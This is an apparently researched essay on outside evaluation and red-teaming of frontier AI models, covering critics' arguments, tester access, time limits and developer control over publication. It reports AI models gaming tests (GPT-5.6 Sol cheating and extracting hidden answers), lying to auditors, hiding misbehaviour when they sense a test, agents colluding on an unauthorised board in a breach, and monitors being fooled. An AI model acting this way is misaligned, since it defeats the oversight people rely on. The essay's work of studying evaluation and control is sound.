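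Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model to answer them, so SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and gives companies only summary scores. Technology may eventually protect both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure access in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried a system that hides each party's material from the other, but as of January 2026 only on small models that were not in commercial use. Until such systems work at full scale, the available precautions conflict, because a company that monitors an evaluator's laptop to protect its model weights may also be able to watch the evaluator's tests.

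## The critics' case that red-teaming mainly serves the developer

Better contracts would make outside tests more reliable, but some scholars think the main problem is the tests' purpose. A developer typically commissions a test when a product is nearly finished, asks which outputs are bad and fixes some of them. It can then tell customers and regulators that outsiders have tested the product. Even if the testers had deep access and full editorial control, the developer could still decide alone whether to release the product and where to use it.

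Suppose a company is about to sell a city a chatbot to replace the staff who answer tenants' questions about eviction. Red-teamers, some of them tenants, might show that it sometimes misstates the law, and the company could correct those answers. Some tenants may also object to losing a person they can talk to, but no prompt can demonstrate that objection, so the results omit it. If the company advertises that tenants helped test the chatbot, people may assume the tenants approved of it.

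### The research behind the argument

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this argument most fully in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events: a contest at the DEF CON security conference, a test of how models answer questions about elections, and a workshop in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on uses of AI in Black life. The Alliance had helped host the DEF CON contest, so it was partly criticising its own work.

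Singh and colleagues argue that public red-teaming reflects an imbalance of power, because the public may judge finished systems but not shape those still in development. Most of the practitioners they interviewed thought red-teaming worked best just before release, after other checks, but major changes are expensive by then. One auditor said the findings might contribute to fine-tuning, a cheaper round of extra training, but would not justify spending millions of dollars to retrain a large model. Another interviewee thought OpenAI should not start training GPT-5 until it had dealt with what red-teamers found in GPT-4, but red-teamers could not insist on that.

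Developers could reply that a model is never really finished, since today's findings help train the next one. Singh and colleagues accept that the findings are useful for training, but compare this kind of participation to the "report" button on social media. A user who reports a post has to choose a category such as harassment or hate speech, and the platform doesn't record whatever the category leaves out. Similarly, red-teamers who write prompts and label the answers reduce their concerns to entries in a dataset.

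*Experimental Publics*, an essay from the same research project, distinguishes two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback turns a concern into something engineers can use to improve a system, such as a measure of how often a model breaks company policy. Deliberative feedback starts a public argument about priorities and who should answer for the consequences. The essay's example of deliberative feedback is the protest by artists who say that developers trained image generators on their work without consent or payment, a complaint that improving the images would not resolve.

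The interviews also suggest that developers rarely told contracted red-teamers what they had done about the findings. One academic knew only that the company might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters, and could not tell whether it ever did. Because of NDAs, contracted testers often chose not to discuss a safety problem with the company, fearing that speaking publicly about it later would then break the agreement.

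These accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. Singh and colleagues found interviewees through their own networks and referrals, and did most of the interviews in 2023. They list only three interviewees as contracted red-teamers, although others had also tested for developers. The evidence that red-teaming gives companies unearned credibility is even weaker. One student at DEF CON said that the companies appeared to be listening to communities while "just harvesting data", but the researchers did not measure whether such events make the public trust a company more.

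### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) relied on published documents instead of interviews. It examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

A review of six red-teaming exercises found that their purpose was often vague. Many organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping that testers would explore widely, but testers with little time returned to whatever kind of attack was easiest. Crowdworkers and people at live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Only three of the six published any examples of the harmful behaviour, and none disclosed its full cost.

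All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers usually proposed more training as the remedy and rarely or never mentioned keeping a model out of certain settings. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the test itself as assurance and says little about what it found or fixed. They see a structural reason why nobody stops a release. A company's own team may never recommend stopping one because of conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to enforce it.

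Their best-known charge is that red-teaming can verge on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The charge is aimed at those who offer red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and report that in all six cases it revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* gives a similarly mixed assessment of one of the company's public contests. It calls the contest meaningful progress, but says outsiders cannot rule out "accountability theater" without knowing whether findings change anything.

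The finding about releases is also limited, because six cases from the early years of commercial chatbots cannot show that red-teaming never stops a release. Feffer and colleagues found these cases by searching for public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandoned a model after a bad test would have had little reason to publish a report.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of these complaints now have at least a partial answer. AEF-1 supplies the common reporting standard that Feffer and colleagues could not find, and OpenAI's plan to build tests around safety claims would give each test a clearer purpose. OpenAI's public reply to its gpt-oss reviewers also shows that a developer can account for what it does with outside advice.

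These changes mostly help specialist evaluators, and the narrow focus the critics describe has persisted. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers still concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook problems that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. In 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* likewise found that practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the specific user. Testers of the eviction chatbot might therefore check whether it states the law correctly, but not whether a frightened caller who speaks little English would understand the answer.

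### What the critics want instead

The critics' first demand is that the people a system affects help choose the questions. When a company organises an exercise, it predicts how its model will affect the world. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* points out that these predictions influence who joins the team, which scenarios it tests and what the developer does afterwards. If the company doesn't foresee a harm, it may not invite anyone who would notice it.

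Singh and colleagues cite the AIDS activists who helped to shape US government-sponsored medical research without being scientists. The AI events they observed were more modest. A news organisation and an academic lab ran an election test in which state and local officials and other experts judged five models' answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. At the Tulsa event, one participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model could not answer. People outside the companies had more say over the questions at both events, but they were still testing existing models.

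Some interviewees doubted that the public should have a larger role. A specialist in AI governance complained that companies were already recruiting testers with no relevant training. A government expert who helped organise a public event said that people do not care about the details of AI design and "just want to be protected". *Experimental Publics* replies with the philosopher John Dewey's argument that citizens need not carry out expert investigations themselves, but must be able to judge how the results bear on their common concerns. For example, a tenant can judge that a wrong court date from a chatbot would do more harm than a rude reply without knowing how to jailbreak it.

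Deciding who speaks for the tenants is harder. Some may prefer a chatbot because it answers after the office has closed. Singh and colleagues accept that there is no single public interest and want places where people can deliberate, but they do not explain how a divided public would reach a decision that binds a company.

The critics also want red-teamers to test organisations, not only models. Military and computer-security red teams have long done this. In one of their methods, the pre-mortem, participants assume that a plan has failed and work out why. Will Pearce, a security practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, said that his job as a red-teamer had been to tell organisations that they needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. Another practitioner would ask who made a model, what it will connect to, and whether an intruder could replace the copy on a public website.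 Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming the whole development process as well as the model.

The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would do much of the same work, but they would use the industry's best practices as their standard, whereas a red team might question those practices. Singh and colleagues quote Gregory Fontenot, a former head of the US military's red-team school, who observed that the Titanic's builders and crew had followed best practices.

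Finally, the critics want testers to be able to say that a product should not ship. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers. Organisers should state before the test how much risk they would accept, and afterwards who is responsible for repairs and how anyone will check that they worked. If the risk limit is set in advance, a result beyond it is a reason to delay the release, and the company can less easily treat it as one more item to fix. Feffer and colleagues also suggest combining inside and outside testers and making their recommendations public in some way. The outsiders would still have no veto, but the company would have to overrule them openly.

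Singh and colleagues would judge a product by whether it meets a "reasonable expectation of safety". They ask whether a person showed that expectation, for example by following the usage policy, and whether a democratic public would consider it reasonable. Their example is Jake Moffatt, who bought Air Canada tickets after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable, noting that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Singh and colleagues hope such experiences will help developers identify harms earlier. But the approach relies on evidence from people a product has already harmed, so it is better suited to compensating them than to stopping a new kind of product before launch.

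### Whether any commissioned test could succeed

The most extreme version of the critics' view would be impossible to disprove, because it would count every result as a win for the developer. For the same reason, it could not help anyone design a better test. If testers find nothing, the company gets unearned reassurance. If they find flaws and the company fixes them, it gets a better product and credit for listening. Even a damning public report could serve as proof of the company's openness.

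Commissioned tests have also protected people, through fixes like those to DALL-E and GPT-4o and public warnings like the one about the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. These accounts come from OpenAI, which can choose which successes to announce, but they are specific enough to show that commissioned testing can do more than improve a company's image.

Feffer and colleagues describe a case that suggests fixes may depend on publicity. Researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI changed the product only after the researchers published their paper 90 days later, and it amended its terms of use to forbid the attack. Nobody had commissioned the work, but the case gives some support to the evaluators' view that the right to publish can change what a developer does.

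The critics still see value in red-teaming. Singh and colleagues call prompt-based testing valuable, and Feffer and colleagues consider existing tests necessary but perhaps insufficient. One academic told Singh and colleagues that contract work for several companies had largely benefited both sides. A human-rights specialist used such work as evidence for her own assessments.

Their proposals imply a standard that a commissioned test could meet. The people likely to be affected would choose some of the questions, the organisers would say in advance what result should delay or restrict the release, and the company would later report what it had done about the findings. A developer could agree to all of this and still own the product and make the final decision.

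A developer might also respond by making the test easier. Singh and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure could lead companies to run tests less often or make them easier to pass, and cite organisations that have taken vulnerable machines offline before a security test. A developer would have a stronger motive to do this if a bad result could stop a launch. If it still chose the testers and the scope, it could avoid a bad result without fixing anything.

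## Whether limits on access, scope and time change what testers find

Developers, evaluators and critics disagree first about access. Developers would show testers only what a given question requires. Evaluators want to see what the company's own risk assessors see, and critics doubt that access matters much while the company alone decides what to release. Part of this disagreement is factual. If a tester with an ordinary account and a week to work would find nearly everything that one working inside the company would find, strict limits do the public very little harm.

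### What each kind of access lets a tester answer

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. She asks the public product for help in a hundred different ways, and it refuses every time. She has learned that an ordinary user who tries those approaches will probably get nothing useful, but not whether the model has the knowledge to help. A cap on requests may also stop her from trying enough variations to be confident.

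A red-teamer with access to a helpful-only model can test what the model is able to do without refusals, which matters because someone may later find a way past the safeguards. If the helpful-only version gives a good answer and the guarded version refuses, the tester also learns how much depends on those safeguards. A bad answer from the helpful-only version is harder to interpret. The model may not know the subject, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

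The chain of thought can help her decide. If the reasoning contains the right method and the answer leaves it out, the score understates the model's ability. The model may also write in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, as GPT-5.5 did when Apollo Research tested it. However, a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. She could also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, or fine-tune the model on her own examples to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

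Access to earlier checkpoints lets an external tester examine when a behaviour appeared and whether it later stopped showing. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model might begin to game its training partway through, and that further training might hide this tendency without removing it. Someone who tested only the final version would see a well-behaved model whether the tendency was gone or only hidden.

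To find out why a behaviour appeared, a tester needs training data and internal records. The data can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and the records can show what staff did when they noticed it. For example, staff might see alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that after enough repetitions it becomes hard to distinguish from directly training the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. The tester could not tell from any version of the model how many times this had happened.

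*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by how much of a model's internals a tester can see. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, and can include helpful-only models, checkpoints and chains of thought. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets. For example, a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its next words may be able to deduce its size and architecture.

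The paper treats model access, information about the model and testing time separately because a company cannot fully make up for withholding one by supplying another. Without white-box access, a tester who has read all the training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). A thousand pages of documents are also of little use to a tester who has only three days. The paper combines the three into packages, partly to help specify what the EU's requirement of "appropriate" access means.

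### Missed dangers and false alarms

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect more access to reduce both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has, and false positives, where they overestimate the danger. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a short, shallow test is more likely to miss an approach that would have revealed the ability. With more time, testers can rerun a surprising result, and with more information, they can check whether the test resembles the product that people will use. Developers therefore also have a reason to give testers more time and information, since a rushed tester may publish an alarming figure that a second run would have corrected.

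The best evidence that deeper access matters comes from experiments that examine one model in more than one way. In a joint project, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning that showed the model was aware of being tested. Inserting such reasoning reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could not edit the reasoning would have seen only the 13.2% rate, and would not have known how much it depended on the model suspecting a test. But the editing may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 24.2% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use.

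Anthropic made a more direct comparison with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs in the model's chain of thought that it recognised a test in 0.8% of cases, and unspoken signs in its internals in 6.5%. If the second method is reliable, a tester with access only to the chain of thought would have missed most of the cases in which the model recognised a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, certain kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that the awareness was affecting the results.

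Both experiments support the evaluators, but neither compared two equally skilled outside teams with different access to the same model. Both also studied models recognising tests, where seeing inside the model should help more than usual. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Their evidence that such methods uncover other hidden behaviours came from models whose weights anyone can download.

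### METR's tests of GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2022 and early 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Preliminary experiments suggested that the model was ineffective at this. The team used several versions of the model, but it could not fine-tune them and did not have the version that OpenAI later released.

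The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. According to OpenAI's system card, both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions, and a reliable judgement would require the testers to examine the final model and do their own fine-tuning.

Some people mistook METR's GPT-4 test for an audit. In 2024 METR said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others had been informal pilots, and it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought outside evaluators needed. The restrictions on the GPT-4 test are not known to have hidden a dangerous ability, but they made a negative result on an earlier version weak evidence about the model the public received.

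METR had far more access and information when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and advice on setting up the software around the model. OpenAI also answered questions about its internal use of AI and shared reports of misbehaviour. METR (2026) still could not produce a capability measurement it considered robust.

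The difficulty was cheating. On some software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods, and in one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon at 50% reliability. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

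| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Deeper access to the model would not have fixed the test itself. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Better tasks can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said a harder cybersecurity test would require his team to buy unpublished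 software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Access helped METR interpret the failed measurement, because a tester who knew only which tasks the model had passed would have counted the cheating as success. METR also used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Because those scores came from the developer of the model, this conclusion was less independent than one based on a sound measurement by METR would have been.

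### Months, weeks and days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a cut from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and its report covered both OpenAI's staff and other groups that assess the models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, which one current tester called "reckless". When another outlet asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

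Published records support some of this. According to a METR note preserved by Longterm Wiki, METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators also had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks. They said they often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits.

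A limit on tokens per minute can use up a short testing period. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the tester wants five attempts at each, and every attempt uses 10 million tokens. The test needs 10 billion tokens, which would take about a week of continuous running at a million tokens a minute, without allowing time to fix a mistake and start again. If each attempt used 100 million tokens, the test would take about ten weeks. The larger budget per attempt can change the result, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute compared these two budgets.

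That result, which concerns computing budgets, is the closest thing to a measurement of what short tests miss. The newspaper reports contain testimony about how long people had, but this isn't evidence that they overlooked something. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they must rely on existing tests and usually cannot build new ones or rerun those that fail. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving evaluators the same model for different periods. OpenAI could also have become faster at testing since GPT-4, in which case the number of days would exaggerate the loss.

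Longer tests can delay a release, and if the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime, testers may spend a month on a version that nobody will use. Evaluators also have little power to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this dependence led to the short testing periods and limited connections.

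### Problems that begin before the final checkpoint

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that no amount of testing on a final checkpoint could have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because they arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious harm inside the company before anyone considers releasing it. Whether it does depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by sending prompts. A finished model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion because it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

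OpenAI's own chronology supports the argument about timing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the misbehaviour to training runs in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 12 May an agent left the first message on what became an unauthorised message board, which agents used to communicate when they should have been working separately. The scope of outside testing mattered at least as much as its timing in this case, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible. A test limited to forthcoming products would have excluded that model at every stage.

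METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, more than six weeks after that first message, shows how easily an outsider could be reassured. METR was encouraged that OpenAI's monitoring had detected misbehaviour and that the company had shared what it found. But METR warned that future models might learn to evade the monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

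Testing the final checkpoint still revealed a dangerous tendency. METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and OpenAI later named cheating as a primary driver of the incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. But testing a finished model could not reveal what another model was already doing inside the company.

Employees did not prevent the breach, so it is harder to show that outsiders with the same access would have. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, according to OpenAI, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during training, but it used monitors that it had improved with hindsight. An embedded assessor might have missed the same signs. However, Apollo Research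 argues that a developer's alignment teams are rushed and have little commercial reason to look for problems that users won't notice, whereas outsiders could make this their whole job.

For models that deliberately hide their aims, the value of testing earlier checkpoints is still theoretical. Apollo Research reasons that such a model can escape detection only if it avoids visibly bad actions and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. Earlier checkpoints would help if the model was worse at avoiding such actions at that stage, or if its reasoning was easier to interpret. Apollo thinks this is likely but is "very uncertain", and nobody has yet seen such a model emerge outside an experiment. Apollo also notes that outsiders can assess checkpoints while training continues, so the work need not delay a release.

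An outside check can also come too early. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and private information about how they used and monitored AI. This pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took place before the training runs that led to the breach. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training surpasses the previous best, and again after significant changes to a released system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. The pilot that Apollo Research and OpenAI agreed on in November covers four months of training, evaluation and internal use.

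The clearest example of a finding that depended on inside access comes from Anthropic. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer. Inside access mattered because the monitoring system was not part of any model that an outsider could have queried.

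Ajeya Cotra was one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research who examined the Hugging Face breach. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls initially assuming from public statements that a few agents had escaped separately, or that they had all come from one evaluation. The investigators instead found about 1,200 agents communicating illicitly, of which 700 had worked together on the attack. This is one person's recollection, and OpenAI made several key details public a week after the investigation began. Outsiders would therefore have learned part of the story without the investigation, but only the details OpenAI chose to disclose.

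Even these investigators worked under tight limits. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, they had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could study what the model involved had written and done, but they could not query it, so they could not test their explanation of its behavior by putting it back in a similar situation.

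## Who controls the publication of findings

Testers with good access may find a serious problem and still be unable to tell anyone. Their contracts determine what they may publish, and are usually confidential. In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release.

### The terms in OpenAI's contracts

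Two of the three excerpts call the tester a "Supplier" and define confidential information broadly. The definition covers anything about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research that the supplier learns while doing the work. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the supplier's own work product. The excerpts don't define "work product", but it presumably means whatever the supplier produces for the job.

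Unreleased models are also confidential, along with their outputs and any work product that the supplier "created or discovered" by using them. An individual version or snapshot counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date on which the supplier proposes to publish.

Suppliers must keep all of this information in strict confidence and may use it only for their work for OpenAI. The duty doesn't cover information they already had, information they rightfully got from someone else, or information that became public through no fault of theirs.

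Suppliers may use their results for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication, provided they do not reveal confidential information without advance written permission. They must also submit the text to OpenAI and get its written approval before any publication or disclosure, even if the text contains nothing confidential. The excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer, so the company could block a report by not replying. The full contracts may restrict OpenAI more on these points.

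The third excerpt is less restrictive. It refers to a "Researcher" and uses different legal terms, which suggests it comes from another kind of agreement. Under it, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version OpenAI has made generally available. Results from any other version need written approval.

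This excerpt also lets researchers disclose what a law or court order requires, including test results. They must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek a protective order or other confidential treatment, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The exception does not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator, although a whistleblower law might protect one.

### Following one flaw through the clauses

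Suppose that in March 2026 a tester finds that an unreleased OpenAI coding agent sometimes deletes a customer's backups and then reports that it has saved them. She can tell OpenAI straight away, but whether she can tell anyone else depends on which terms she signed and what OpenAI does with the model.

| What OpenAI does | Under the supplier terms | Under the researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Has not yet released the model | She needs written approval | She needs written approval until March 2028 |
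| Releases the version she tested | She needs written approval | She may publish non-commercial research on that version |
| Releases only a repaired version | She needs written approval | She needs written approval until March 2028 |
| Never releases the model | She needs written approval, and the excerpts give no end date | She needs written approval until March 2028 |

Wherever the table gives a date, trade secrets stay confidential for longer.

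Before the release, the red-teamer cannot warn a hospital that plans to buy the agent or ask a tester at another organisation whether they have seen the same thing.

If OpenAI releases the model with the flaw still in it, a researcher can open an ordinary account, reproduce the problem and publish the result. A supplier would still need approval to publish its original work. The excerpts do not make clear whether a new test the supplier ran from an ordinary account would also count as its work product.

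Fixing a flaw makes the finding harder to publish. If an external red-teamer reports a flaw and OpenAI trains it out of the model before release, the faulty version never becomes public and her finding stays confidential. Customers are better off, but outsiders can't learn how late in development the flaw survived or ask whether the fix removed its cause.

If OpenAI never releases the model, its own staff may still use it. This danger is realistic because OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. In March 2028 a researcher could probably publish that the agent deleted backups, because that would hardly help a competitor and so is difficult to call a trade secret. An explanation of how the training caused the deletion might be a trade secret. If OpenAI disagreed with her about what counts as one, she would have to decide whether to risk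 a lawsuit.

Two years is also a long time in AI. METR published its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only ten months apart.

### How OpenAI has used its power of approval

METR's report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what the public version left out:

- details and specific language from an "assurance checklist";
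- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The checklist, a set of questions for OpenAI, was still important evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements of the model were not misleading. The exact wording of such answers can matter. In a later summary, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been under no "direct training pressure" to hide misaligned reasoning, which leaves open whether the company had also ruled out indirect pressure.

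That summary appears in the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR published in November 2025, again with OpenAI's approval. METR said it had not verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. It used 20 hours as an upper limit on the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach in the next six months. It assumed, among other things, that OpenAI could have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days before the release. METR chose that figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and then received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. OpenAI therefore did not influence the original choice, but readers cannot check whether the information justified METR's added confidence.

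In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property but would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

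In practice, OpenAI has let evaluators publish unflattering findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* says GPT-5 would submit false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

METR's assurance that its conclusions were unchanged also appeared in reports that OpenAI had approved. The assurance is still useful evidence because, although OpenAI could have removed a complaint about the review, it could hardly have forced METR to make a false statement. The greater weakness is that METR relied on an informal understanding. A company would be most tempted to use its written rights against a finding that threatened a major launch, and there is no public record of how OpenAI would behave in that situation.

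Better access also gives the developer more power over the report. METR can publish freely if it tests only a public model, but it may miss a great deal. Studying private documents and raw chains of thought as well should improve its judgement, but more of its conclusions will then depend on information that OpenAI can keep secret.

### Conclusions without the evidence behind them

Several developers have let METR publish its conclusions while controlling which non-public evidence appears with them. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a private report each. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public version, but they did not get editorial control.

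The public report contained uncomfortable conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main one, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR also said that its researcher at Anthropic had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

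A company's control over which evidence is published can mislead readers even when evaluators write their own conclusions. The company might approve an example in which its monitoring worked and refuse one in which the monitoring failed. When several companies take part, a candid one may look worse than a rival that kept its embarrassing incidents private. No public evidence shows that any of the four companies did this.

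Anthropic has tried a different method, writing the risk report itself and having METR review it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging human work was "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, also drew on an unredacted version and summarizes what Anthropic withheld from the public.

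Letting an outside reviewer read unpublished material gives the public a second opinion on evidence it can't see. METR read five passages missing from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Readers therefore don't have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the missing passages contain, though they do have to trust METR.

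METR has also used such a review to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it examined the company's argument about the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It kept the original online and explained how the two differed.

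METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also shows how a report can lack evidence without containing any redactions, which would at least let readers see that something is missing. Anthropic's argument relied on non-public information that the company had left out, and METR did not review whether the omission was appropriate.

Anthropic withheld far more evidence later that year. It could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some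 redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research might help others do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. But the redactions also withheld ambiguous evidence from other experts, who might have interpreted it differently. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain.

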